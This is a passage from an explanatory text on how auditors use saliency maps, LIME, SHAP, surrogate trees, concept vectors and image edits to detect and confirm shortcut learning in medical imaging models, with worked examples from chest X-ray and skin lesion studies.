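Grad-CAM produces the same map for these networks, apart from a constant factor and the removal of negative values. The gradient of the score with respect to any cell of feature map $k$ is $w_k/(HW)$, so the Grad-CAM weights are proportional to the network's weights $w_k$. Chapagai and colleagues confirmed this on eight X-rays, where the two maps differed by at most 0.00002, with a peak value of about 31.

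A heatmap and a pneumonia score are computed from the same numbers, so a developer who presents a strong heatmap alongside a high score gives no additional reason to believe that the patient has pneumonia. The map does show where in the image the evidence is, which the score does not, and an auditor can use that to look for a hospital token. Display software tends to rescale each map to its own maximum, so a map for a very low score can look as vivid as one for a high score.

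The identity holds for the full map and the raw score, but not for the probability or for networks with further layers between the averaging and the score.

### Occlusion

An auditor with access only to a model's outputs can cover part of the image and see how the score changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square over photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The attribution of a patch $p$ is the drop in the score:

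$$O_p = S(x) - S(x \text{ with } p \text{ covered})$$

In one photograph, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network predicted "tennis ball" instead because the picture also contained a ball.

The result depends on the size of the square, how far it moves each time and what fills it. The score may change just because the network was not trained on X-rays with grey squares in them. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that fills the square with random pixels, which are also unusual in an X-ray.

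Occlusion misses a feature when other parts of the image carry the same information. In the NIH X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, most regions were each enough to identify the hospital, so covering any one region might hardly change the score of a model that relied on hospital identity. The occlusion map would then be nearly blank even though the model depended on the shortcut.

### LIME

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It hides many parts of the image at once and fits a simple surrogate to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any model whose outputs the user can obtain. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe the default settings of the image version, which works as follows:

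1. A segmentation program divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour or brightness.
2. LIME makes 1,000 altered copies of the image. In each copy, every superpixel has a 50% chance of being hidden, and the patch's average colour fills the space.
3. The model scores each copy.
4. LIME gives each copy a weight that depends on how close it is to the original.
5. LIME fits a linear model that predicts the scores from which superpixels are visible.

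For copy $j$, let $z_{ji}$ be 1 if superpixel $i$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and let $S_j$ be the model's score. LIME chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimize

$$\sum_j \pi_j\Big(S_j - \beta_0 - \sum_i \beta_i z_{ji}\Big)^2 + \Omega(\beta)$$

The coefficient $\beta_i$ is the attribution of superpixel $i$, $\pi_j$ is the closeness weight and $\Omega$ is a complexity penalty. In the original version, $\Omega$ limits the explanation to $K$ superpixels, which makes the linear model sparse. The default image software instead uses a mild penalty that keeps all the superpixels, then usually highlights the five with the largest positive coefficients.

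The weights make the explanation less local than the name suggests. If a copy has a fraction $q$ of its superpixels hidden, the default weight is

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-q})^2}{2\nu^2}\right), \qquad \nu = 0.25$$

This gives a weight of 1 to the original image, about 0.50 when half is hidden and about 0.0003 when everything is hidden. But an image with 100 superpixels will nearly always have between 40 and 60 of them hidden, and the weights in that range only vary from 0.67 to 0.34. The fit therefore depends mostly on images with about half their superpixels missing, which don't look like any patient's X-ray.

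The way an image is divided into patches, called superpixels, also affects which areas LIME marks as important. Noise in medical images can change the patches' shapes and sizes, so *LIMEcraft* (2021), a variant of LIME, lets users draw them themselves. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) compared segmentation programs on images of malaria. The default program did worse than the alternatives. The best one cut the image into small, even patches, though these may not suit diseases with large, irregular features.

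Garreau and Mardaoui point out that LIME can give an important superpixel a coefficient near zero if the fill colour closely resembles what it replaces. For example, a uniformly dark pocket of air looks almost the same after LIME fills it with its own average colour. Chapagai and colleagues filled hidden patches with black, which wouldn't help here because the pocket is already dark.

Because the copies are random, running LIME again with a different seed can give a different explanation. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, Wang, Song and Wang (2026) consider this instability a reason to avoid LIME for high-stakes clinical decisions. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the coefficients converge as the number of copies grows, but the number their proof requires rises with the seventh power of the number of superpixels, so the proof offers little reassurance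 in practice. Rerunning LIME with several seeds is a more useful check.

### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP divides a score among features using a rule from game theory. Lloyd Shapley's rule shares out the winnings of a team by considering every order in which its members could have joined, and giving each member the average amount by which the winnings rose on joining. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the members and the model's score as the winnings. With $M$ features, the attribution of feature $i$ is

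$$\phi_i = \sum_{T} \frac{|T|!\,(M-|T|-1)!}{M!}\Big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\Big]$$

The sum covers every set $T$ of the other features, including the empty set. The value $v(T)$ is the score when only the features in $T$ are known, and $|T|$ is the number of features in $T$. The fraction is the share of all orders of the features in which exactly those in $T$ come before $i$.

Suppose a pneumonia model uses two features of an X-ray, an opacity in the lung and a hospital marker. With neither feature the score is 0.1. It is 0.3 with the opacity alone, 0.6 with the marker alone and 0.9 with both. There are two possible orders:

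| Order | Added by the opacity | Added by the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity first | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Marker first | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The two values add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9. The hospital marker accounts for more than two thirds of that rise, which should worry an auditor.

The Shapley values do not show that the two features interact. Separately, the opacity adds 0.2 and the marker adds 0.5, for a total of 0.7. The remaining 0.1 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley rule splits it equally between them. A model in which the opacity always added 0.25 and the marker always added 0.55 would get the same explanation. The values also depend on the scale. If the explanation uses the logarithm of the odds instead of the probability, the opacity's share of the total rises from 31%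 to 36%.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind with three properties. The attributions must add up to the score, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall when a change to the model makes that feature contribute more. Attributions from integrated gradients also add up to the score, but can divide it very differently. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers. For inputs of 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients assign the whole output to the 1, because the 3 is never the smaller number on the path from the baseline. Shapley values give each input half, because the output stays at zero until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

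Defining a missing feature is harder, because a model needs a complete input. Lundberg and Lee define $v(T)$ as the average score over cases that have the same values for the known features $T$. Because this average is hard to compute, practical versions often fill in the missing features with values from other patients, as if all features were independent. The method used to handle missing features can determine whether a shortcut appears in the explanation.

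A second model ignores the hospital marker and gives 0.9 to any X-ray with an opacity and 0.1 to the rest. Half of all patients have an opacity, but 80% of those with the marker do. Under Lundberg and Lee's definition, knowing only that the marker is present raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.74. For a patient with both features, the opacity therefore gets 0.28 of the 0.40 rise above the average score, and the marker gets 0.12 even though the model ignores it. If the software treats the features as independent, the opacity gets the full 0.40 and the marker gets zero.

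An auditor who wants to know what the model relies on should therefore prefer the version that assumes independence. But this version scores combinations of features that may never occur together, such as one patient's blood pressure with another's medication, and the model's response to such inputs may mean little. Many measurements in medical records also overlap, and Wang and colleagues warn that SHAP can divide credit arbitrarily between closely related ones, such as two measures of kidney function.

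### Why LIME and SHAP can disagree on the same scores

LIME can also explain the four scores in the pneumonia example. With equal weights for all four points, the best linear fit is 0.075 + 0.25 for the opacity + 0.55 for the marker. These coefficients match the Shapley values, but the fit predicts 0.875 for the actual X-ray instead of 0.9. With LIME's default weights, and ignoring its small penalty, the coefficients change to about 0.30 and 0.60:

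| Method | Opacity | Marker | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| LIME, default weights | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

By default, the image with neither feature has a weight of only 0.0003, so the other three images determine the fitted line almost completely. Each coefficient is therefore close to the drop in score when that feature alone is removed, which is what occlusion measures. The fitted line gives a score of about zero for the image with neither feature, although the model gives 0.1.

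Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights would make a LIME-style fit return Shapley values. The resulting method, Kernel SHAP, gives infinite weight to the image with all features and to the image with none, which forces the line to pass exactly through 0.9 and 0.1. The two coefficients must therefore add up to 0.8, and the values that best fit the remaining two points are 0.25 and 0.55.

An equal-weight fit always gives the Shapley values when there are two features, but usually not when there are more. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a detector that responds only if every part of a shape is visible. When the shape extends over $p$ superpixels, LIME gives each of them about $1/2^{p-1}$, whereas the Shapley value of each is $1/p$. For ten superpixels, these values are about 0.002 and 0.1. Only about one in 1,000 random copies would have all ten visible, so a default run of LIME could easily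 miss the pattern. This is a serious weakness if an auditor suspects a shortcut that extends over much of the image.

The methods can agree much better on smoother models. Garreau and Mardaoui found in experiments that LIME's coefficients for such models were similar to integrated gradients summed over each superpixel.

### A surrogate for the whole model

A global surrogate imitates a model over all patients instead of explaining one case. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, fitted decision trees to a random forest that predicts the risk of type 2 diabetes from 384 features of a patient's record, such as diagnoses and prescriptions. A random forest combines many decision trees and is too large to read, but a person can follow the yes-or-no questions in a single small tree.

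The method first estimates how the features are distributed among the patients. It then generates artificial patients from this distribution, obtains the forest's prediction for each and looks for the question that best separates high-risk from low-risk predictions. It repeats this in each branch of the tree with new artificial patients, so that even the deepest questions are chosen using plenty of data. The tree is trained on the forest's predictions, so the true diagnoses are not required.

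The fidelity of a surrogate $T$ is how often it agrees with the model $f$ on patients set aside for testing:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{number of test patients with } T(x) = f(x)}{\text{number of test patients}}$$

For predictions with two possible outcomes, Bastani and colleagues replaced this with an F1 score, a measure of agreement that penalizes both missed positives and false positives and has a maximum of 1. On a prostate cancer dataset, a forest scored 0.749 against the true diagnoses, while the tree scored 0.900 against the forest's predictions. High fidelity therefore doesn't mean that either model is accurate.

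The diabetes tree revealed what looks very much like a shortcut. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, it classified those with certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low risk. A doctor suggested that these patients had recently seen a physician, who might have started preventive treatment. Consistent with this, patients in this group with no earlier visit had a higher risk than those with one. Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the forest itself showed the pattern. A standard ranking of the forest's features would not have revealed it, since none of the diagnoses was in the top 40. Abdominal pain, one of these diagnoses, was very slightly associated with high risk overall but with low risk within this group.

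A fidelity score is limited as evidence about shortcuts because it measures only whether the surrogate's outputs agree with the original model's. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes this from agreement in how the two models reach their outputs. Suppose a model reads a hospital's tag, and each hospital has a single scanner. A surrogate tree given the scanner but not the tag could match every prediction, for a fidelity of 100%, but its rules would rely on a feature the model never used.

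A surrogate can also have high average fidelity but poor fidelity for some patients. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) fitted global surrogates to several models and compared their fidelity across subgroups. Subgroup fidelity differed from the average by 0 to 13.5%, and gaps remained even when the original models had been trained on balanced numbers from each subgroup. An auditor should ask for fidelity within clinically important groups, such as untreated patients.

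The tree depends on its settings and on chance. Adding questions usually increases the tree's fidelity but makes it harder to read. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the diabetes forest with 2,000 artificial patients per question, on average 52% of the corresponding questions in any two trees were identical. With 20,000 patients per question, 67% were identical. A question that appears in only one of several trees is therefore weak evidence about the model.

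### Cost and suitable data

The table shows what access each method needs and approximately how much computation one explanation takes. For the global surrogate, the figure is instead the computation needed to fit it once for the whole model.

| Method | Access needed | Computation | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | Network internals | One backward pass | Images |
| Integrated gradients | Network internals | 20 to 300 gradient calculations | Images, text and records read by neural networks |
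| Grad-CAM | Network internals | One partial backward pass | Images read by convolutional networks |
| Occlusion | Outputs | One run per position of the square | Images with small, separate features |
| LIME | Outputs | 1,000 runs by default for images | Records, text, images with clear boundaries |
| SHAP | Outputs and a sample of other cases | Doubles with each added feature if exact | Records with few overlapping features |
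| Decision tree surrogate | Outputs and a sample of cases | Thousands of runs | Records with named features |

Occlusion with a 32-pixel square that moves 16 pixels at a time needs 361 model runs for an X-ray of 320 × 320 pixels. Exact Shapley values require about a million combinations for 20 blood tests and more than $10^{30}$ for 100 superpixels. Kernel SHAP therefore scores a random sample of the combinations. Some kinds of model have faster versions, such as TreeSHAP for random forests. With sampling, the result again depends on the random seed, and the choice of comparison patients can also change it.

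Wang and colleagues rate LIME as needing little computation, which is right for patient records. Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a random forest's prediction in under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining one from a large image network took about ten minutes. Computers are faster now, but computing time still affects what researchers test. Chapagai and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps for all 25,554 of their test X-rays but limited LIME and SHAP to at most 500 from each site.

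### What these methods cannot express

A heatmap assigns importance to places, so it poorly describes any property of the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as retro. No set of superpixels can explain this, because the tone is everywhere. The inverted colours of Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays, blur and a scanner's noise texture pose the same problem. Hiding one patch of a blurred image leaves the rest blurred, so occlusion may not identify any patch as important. A class activation map could spread the evidence evenly over the grid, and rescaling the colours would then make small random differences look like hot spots.

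Explanations based on records have a similar limit. SHAP can only assign credit to the variables it is given, and a decision tree can only split on them. The diabetes tree listed nail infections and other diagnoses, but a doctor had to suggest that they indicated a recent visit. Concept-based methods measure a model's sensitivity to a named property such as blur, so they aren't limited to locations in an image, but someone has to think of the property first.

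## Using explanations to look for a shortcut before deployment

A heatmap explains one prediction, but an auditor has to judge a model that will score thousands of patients. Whether the auditor finds a shortcut therefore depends heavily on which explanations they look at and how they compare them.

### Where explanations fit into an audit

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts a general AI auditing method to medicine. The auditor first defines what the model is for (scoping), then lists what could go wrong and ranks the risks (mapping), and then gathers documents, data and earlier results (artifact collection). The auditor next tests the model and, in the last stage (reflection), recommends using, restricting or withdrawing it.

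Saliency maps are mainly useful in testing, when the auditor reads through the model's errors to see what they have in common. Liu and colleagues consider such exploratory tools very useful for this but "not powerful for risk assessment in isolation". A pattern the auditor notices is only a lead. To test it, someone has to label the affected patients, count the errors among them and check the result in a large enough sample.

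In their example, an auditor reviewing a hip fracture model noticed that many of its errors involved abnormal bones or joints. Nobody had labelled these patients, so the audit team went back and labelled all of them. The error rate was 50% in this group and 2.5% overall. Abnormal bones are a weak spot of the model and not a shortcut, but the same steps work for shortcuts:

1. Choose the cases to explain.
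2. Generate the explanations with one method and fixed settings, and record both.
3. Sort the explanations, for example by whether the bright areas lie inside the organ.
4. Form a hypothesis that could turn out to be wrong, such as "the pneumonia score rises when the corner of the image contains a metal token".
5. Pass the hypothesis on for confirmation, which usually means changing the suspected feature and measuring the effect on the score.

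### How many heatmaps to look at

If a shortcut shows in a fraction $p$ of all cases, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen heatmaps include at least one of them is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a shortcut shows in 2% of cases, an auditor who reviews 50 heatmaps has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once, and would need to review 149 for a 95% chance. Because a single strange heatmap is easy to dismiss as a fluke, the auditor may need to see several before recognizing a pattern. The last column of the table gives the chance of seeing at least three.

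| Random heatmaps | At least one affected | At least three affected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 8% |
| 100 | 87% | 32% |
| 149 | 95% | 57% |
| 313 | 99.8% | 95% |

These figures assume that the heatmap reveals the shortcut every time the model uses it and that the auditor recognizes it. If only half of the affected heatmaps look suspicious, the effective rate is 1%, and the auditor needs 299 heatmaps for a 95% chance of seeing one. By the same formula, an auditor who finds nothing suspicious in 50 heatmaps still can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a shortcut that shows in almost 6% of cases.

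Stratified sampling, which means drawing a set number of cases from each group, can work much better than random sampling. Suppose a hospital has five scanners, and a portable one supplies 5% of the images. The shortcut shows in 40% of the portable scanner's images and nowhere else, so it affects 2% of the total. A random sample of 50 contains two or three portable images on average and has a 64% chance of including an affected one. Drawing ten images from each scanner instead raises that chance to more than 99%. If the shortcut is spread evenly over the scanners, the chance is 64% with either method.

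A stratified sample distorts the frequency. In this example, about four of the 50 heatmaps would show the shortcut, which looks like 8%, so the auditor has to weight each scanner by its share of the images to get back to 2%. Stratifying by outcome as well leaves few heatmaps in each group. Five scanners and four outcomes (correct or incorrect, positive or negative) make 20 groups, with two or three heatmaps each. The ranking of risks from the mapping stage can help the auditor decide which groups should get more heatmaps.

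### Why correct predictions belong in the sample

Liu and colleagues start from the model's errors and note that correctly classified cases can help as a comparison. An auditor looking for a shortcut needs those correct cases, because a shortcut mostly produces right answers in the available data. Liu and colleagues also count a right answer as an error if the model reached it through a clearly flawed process.

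Some images of skin lesions, for example, contain a coloured patch that serves as a colour calibration chart. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) trained a standard network on a public collection in which 46% of the benign images had a patch and none of the malignant ones did. The network correctly classified 99.9% of the benign test images with a patch, so an auditor who looked only at its errors would have seen hardly any patches.

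Nauta and colleagues then used software to replace the patches with artificial skin, and the network misclassified 21% of the same lesions as malignant. Pasting patches into 361 images of malignant lesions caused a far more dangerous failure, reducing the share that the network detected from 88.6% to 19.1%. The original data could not have shown this failure directly, because none of its malignant lesions had a patch.

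Retraining the network on images without patches helped, but pasting in patches still reduced detection from 83.9% to 51.2%, possibly because the retraining images included none. The team knew about the patches from earlier research and did not need heatmaps to find them, so the study is better evidence of how much harm a shortcut can do than of how to discover one.

### From strange heatmaps to a hypothesis

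Software can highlight a region, but a person usually has to work out what the highlighted regions have in common. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, tested this step. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. In one, the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf, and in another, a wolf without snow for a husky.

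Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After seeing LIME explanations, which highlighted the snow, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The explanations clearly helped, but an auditor looking at X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital has a harder task. Snow is easy to see and name, the 10 examples included both errors that pointed to it, and nearly half of the students had thought of it without explanations.

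Sorting cases by how much the score changes when part of the image is altered can also help reveal shortcuts. To check their software, Nauta and colleagues used it to replace random areas in images that had no patches, which usually had little effect on the cancer score. In some of the few images where the score dropped sharply, the software had painted over ruler markings. Rulers are more common beside malignant lesions, so this pointed to a possible second shortcut.

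### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

The most thorough search of this kind concerned models that several groups had presented in 2020 as accurate detectors of COVID-19. These groups had taken their X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and their other X-rays from a different one, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and audited them. They used two datasets:

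| | X-rays with COVID-19 | X-rays without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 408 images taken from published figures and websites | 112,120 images from the NIH |
| Dataset II | 1,596 images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270 images from one hospital in Valencia (PadChest) |

Dataset I resembled the data used for the published models. DeGrave and colleagues expected Dataset II to contain fewer shortcuts because both of its sources came from the same region.

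Networks trained on either dataset reached an AUROC above 0.99 on new images from that same dataset. When DeGrave and colleagues tested them on the other dataset, the AUROC fell to 0.76 in one direction and 0.70 in the other. The networks therefore lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5. A 2021 news article from the university's Allen School reports that accuracy fell by half, which is a different and stronger claim.

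A drop like this can have other causes. Simpler networks generalized no better, so the size of the network probably did not cause it. The X-rays in published figures might also have shown more obvious disease than ordinary hospital X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the drop remained.

They then computed saliency maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images instead of using one. Their baselines were X-rays of patients without COVID-19, because a black baseline gives dark pixels no attribution. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where the disease shows. But they also frequently highlighted the markers that indicate the left or right side of the body, as well as arrows and other annotations that appeared only in the images from publications.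 In one positive X-ray the brightest areas were the bottom corners, and in another only the diaphragm was bright. Radiologists don't normally look for COVID-19 in these places. The maps probably highlighted them because the sources differed in how patients stood and in the direction of the X-ray beam.

To see the differences directly, the team trained generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The GANs learned to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative, with a penalty if converting an image and then converting it back did not restore the original. The converted images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as they should, but the GANs also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the image borders.

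A GAN trained this way shows how two sets of images differ, but the diagnostic network may not use those differences. DeGrave and colleagues partly addressed this by running the converted images through their diagnostic networks, which reliably assigned them to the new class. The conversions must therefore have changed features that the networks use, although this test can't show whether those features were in the lungs or the markers.

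Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray showed how much they affected the network's predictions. Putting the positive image's marker on the negative image raised the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to almost 50%. Only four of 1,000 random patches of the same size raised it more. With the negative image's marker, the positive image's probability fell only slightly, to about 99%, so the marker was not the only feature the network relied on.

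### What external data could have missed

The loss of performance on the other dataset had already exposed part of the problem, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that external validation alone is not enough, because some shortcuts also work in new hospitals. Networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the beam in both datasets, and differences in patient positioning also carried over. If more men than women have COVID-19 everywhere, recognizing men can improve a network's score in every hospital, including those used for external validation.

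DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. They reason that about half of the performance disappeared on external data and that shortcuts could explain some of the rest. Their conclusion is plausible, but they showed only that the networks could have used shortcuts and did not measure how much of the external score came from them.

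They also argue that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use, but their study supports the narrower claim that saliency maps can identify particular shortcuts, including shoulder position, which a test score cannot do. A model's reliance on a patient's sex is harder to detect this way because sex shows in the whole shape of the chest, and a heatmap that is bright over the chest looks normal.

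The order of events also matters. According to the Allen School, the team suspected the models because of how other groups had assembled the data. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the researchers set out to pinpoint the shortcuts after performance dropped on new data. They also audited hundreds of models and thousands of X-rays. Janizek told the Allen School that a model may appear to behave well in a few images and that problems become clear only across many.

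### Grouping the explanations of a whole dataset

Few auditors can read thousands of heatmaps, but software can group similar ones so that a person only needs to look at a few from each group. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced a method for this, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), in 2019. *Ensuring medical AI safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) explains that SpRAy computes a heatmap for every image, measures how similar the heatmaps are and sorts them into clusters. An unusual cluster may mean that the model treats those images differently. With ordinary photographs, the method revealed that a model was recognizing horses partly by photographers' watermarks.

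One common measure of the similarity of two heatmaps $r$ and $r'$ is the cosine:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_i r_i r'_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i r_i'^2}}$$

The similarity between two heatmaps is 1 if they have the same pattern and 0 if their bright areas don't overlap. Suppose a hospital token appears in the top left corner of one X-ray and the top right corner of another. On a four-cell grid, the heatmaps might be (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). Their similarity is 0 even though the model used the same token both times. SpRAy on heatmaps therefore only finds shortcuts that stay in about the same place.

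A later version compares what happens inside the network. It uses methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backwards through the network and divides it among the neurons of each layer until it reaches the pixels. The software can keep only each neuron's highest value across the image. If one neuron responds to tokens and another to cloudy lungs, both X-rays in the example would get the values (1, 0), and their similarity would be 1.

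In both versions, a person still has to decide what a cluster means. An unusual cluster could contain patients with a rare form of the disease, whom the model is right to assess differently. The auditor should also run the clustering separately for each diagnosis, because otherwise the clusters may just match the diagnoses.

### Concept activation vectors

Once someone has a suspicion, a concept activation vector (CAV) can help to find more examples. Kim and colleagues introduced these vectors in 2018 to test how sensitive a network is to a concept that a person can name. The auditor collects images with the concept, such as a ruler, and images without it. The software records how strongly each neuron in one layer responds to them and fits a simple linear classifier that separates the two sets. The classifier's weights form the vector $h$, which represents the concept as a direction in that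 layer. For a new image $x$ with neuron responses $a(x)$, the score

$$s(x) = \sum_j h_j\, a_j(x)$$

is high if the image probably contains a ruler. The auditor can then rank the whole dataset by this score and inspect the images at the top.

A high score shows only that the network detects the ruler, not that it uses the ruler to make its prediction. The photoacoustic networks likewise detected the scanner but did not necessarily use it. To test whether the network uses the ruler, the software calculates whether moving the network's responses slightly in the direction $h$ would raise the disease score. The TCAV score is the share of images for which it would. A value near 0.5 suggests no consistent influence, while a value near 0 or 1 suggests that the concept consistently lowers or raises the disease score, respectively. However, the TCAV score ignores the size of the effect, so a tiny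 increase in every image also gives a score of 1.

A CAV also depends on the choice of layer and example images. If most of the images with rulers also show large lesions, the vector may partly represent lesion size.

### Finding and repairing shortcuts in four datasets

Pahde and colleagues combine these tools in a framework called Reveal2Revise. The framework groups explanations to reveal a suspected shortcut, then represents that shortcut with a CAV. The developer then revises the model and tests it again. The team tried the framework on skin lesions, images from inside the digestive tract, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms (ECGs). The images contained real artefacts, including plasters, rulers, insertion tubes and pacemakers. The team also planted a shortcut in one class of each dataset: a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view, a timestamp, extra brightness, and static noise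 in one ECG lead.

The team found every artefact it considered, but no single method was best for all of them. In a network for skin lesions, grouping the heatmaps revealed the black circle, which is always in about the same place. Images with rulers were scattered across all the groups and formed a cluster only when the team compared values inside the network. The extra brightness was hard to recognize from what individual neurons responded to, but easy to find by grouping the images. Some planted shortcuts, such as the ECG noise, were so dominant that they did not stand out as unusual, so the team had to look at the model's typical strategies as well as its outliers.

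Ranking images by their CAV scores also revealed unlabeled rulers and pacemakers in some of the highest-scoring images. An auditor who counts errors by subgroup needs these labels to be correct, so finding missing labels may be one of the more practical uses of the method.

Pahde and colleagues measured reliance on the planted shortcuts by comparing accuracy on clean test images with accuracy after adding the artefact to images of every class. The table shows both figures for one type of network, before repair and after each of two repairs. The first repair briefly retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity to the CAV, and the second removes the CAV's direction from the neuron responses without retraining.

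| Planted shortcut | Original (clean / added) | Penalty (clean / added) | Removal (clean / added) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black circle, skin | 0.87 / 0.28 | 0.86 / 0.76 | 0.82 / 0.59 |
| Timestamp, digestive tract | 0.97 / 0.62 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.83 / 0.92 |
| Brightness, chest X-ray | 0.81 / 0.44 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.72 / 0.76 |

The penalty worked well, although the black circle still lowered the skin network's accuracy by ten percentage points. Simple removal reduced accuracy on clean images in all three datasets, probably because it also suppressed useful features that overlapped with the shortcut.

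The heatmaps poorly indicated whether a repair had worked. In the digestive tract images, 51% of the attribution fell on the timestamp before repair and 34% after the penalty, although adding the timestamp then hardly affected accuracy. Another method, which penalizes sensitivity to the marked pixels, raised accuracy on the altered skin images from 0.28 to 0.51, but the share of attribution on the circle only fell from 55% to 53%. A developer who submits before-and-after heatmaps as proof of a repair should also submit the model's accuracy on altered images before and after the repair.

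External auditors will often be unable to use this framework themselves, because it requires access to the network's internals. Liu and colleagues note that companies rarely grant this access because they want to protect their intellectual property. An auditor could instead ask the developer to run the analysis and hand over the clusters with example images.

### What the successful searches have in common

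Most of these shortcuts were objects that a person could point to, such as a side marker, a watermark, a ruler or a patch of snow. Heatmaps are well suited to such objects. The extra brightness was an exception, but Pahde and colleagues had planted it and knew what to look for.

The investigators also usually had a reason to look. DeGrave and colleagues knew that the labels coincided with the sources, Nauta and colleagues knew about the patches, and Ribeiro and colleagues had chosen the snowy photographs. The horse watermarks seem closest to an unplanned discovery, but they were in ordinary photographs rather than medical images. These cases are good evidence that explanations help to locate and name a shortcut once someone has reason to suspect one, but much weaker evidence that an auditor with no suspicion would find one.

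An auditor can sometimes find such grounds in the data before computing any explanations. Liu and colleagues plotted brain scans from four hospital sites according to the main ways the images varied. When the images were not standardized, the largest differences were between sites. If one of those sites had also supplied most of the patients with a disease, an auditor would have good reason to compare heatmaps between sites.

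## Confirming a suspected shortcut by changing the image or the data

A heatmap that is bright on a hospital's marker suggests that the model relies on the marker. But the heatmap may misrepresent what the model uses, or the marker may have too little effect to change any diagnosis. An auditor can test this by changing the marker, leaving the rest of the image alone and comparing the model's scores before and after. If the score changes, the marker must be responsible, unless the change came from a side effect of the editing. Some features, such as a patient's age, are hard to edit cleanly, so auditors also need tests that compare patients, examine the network's internals or analyse the training data.

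### Removing and inserting an artefact

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pneumonia model gives a mean score of 0.82 to 200 X-rays that show a metal marker. The auditor paints over the marker in every image, and the mean falls to 0.41. As a control, the auditor instead paints over an equally large patch away from the lungs, and the mean falls only to 0.79. The drop due to the marker, beyond the effect of painting, is

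$$(0.82 - 0.41) - (0.82 - 0.79) = 0.38$$

The model relies heavily on the marker in these images. If the control patch had lowered the mean to 0.45, nearly all of the drop could have come from painting over part of the image.

Very different changes in individual images can produce the same mean. The score might halve in every image, or fall to zero in half of them and stay at 0.82 in the rest. The auditor should therefore also look at the change in each image and count how many diagnoses flip. The test doesn't show what the remaining 0.41 is based on, which could be pneumonia or a scanner's noise pattern.

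Inserting the marker into X-rays of healthy patients shows more directly what harm it can do. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* mentions a skin cancer model that produced 40% more false positives when clinicians' markings were visible on the skin. DeGrave and colleagues similarly swapped side markers between X-rays, using random patches as the control.

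A small effect does not clear the model, because other parts of the image may carry the same clue, as in the NIH X-rays. (Researchers also delete pixels to check whether a heatmap is faithful, but that is a test of the explanation method.)

### Why masking needs a control

Masked X-rays look unlike anything in the training data, and a network may react to the mask itself. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) gives an example in which convolutional networks misclassified a photograph whichever small part of it the researchers masked. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) reports that masking random patches of 16 by 16 pixels reduced accuracy faster than masking the most important regions first, which suggests that the hidden content was not all that mattered. The outline of a mask can also reveal what it covers, as when a black patch has the exact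 shape of a chest drain.

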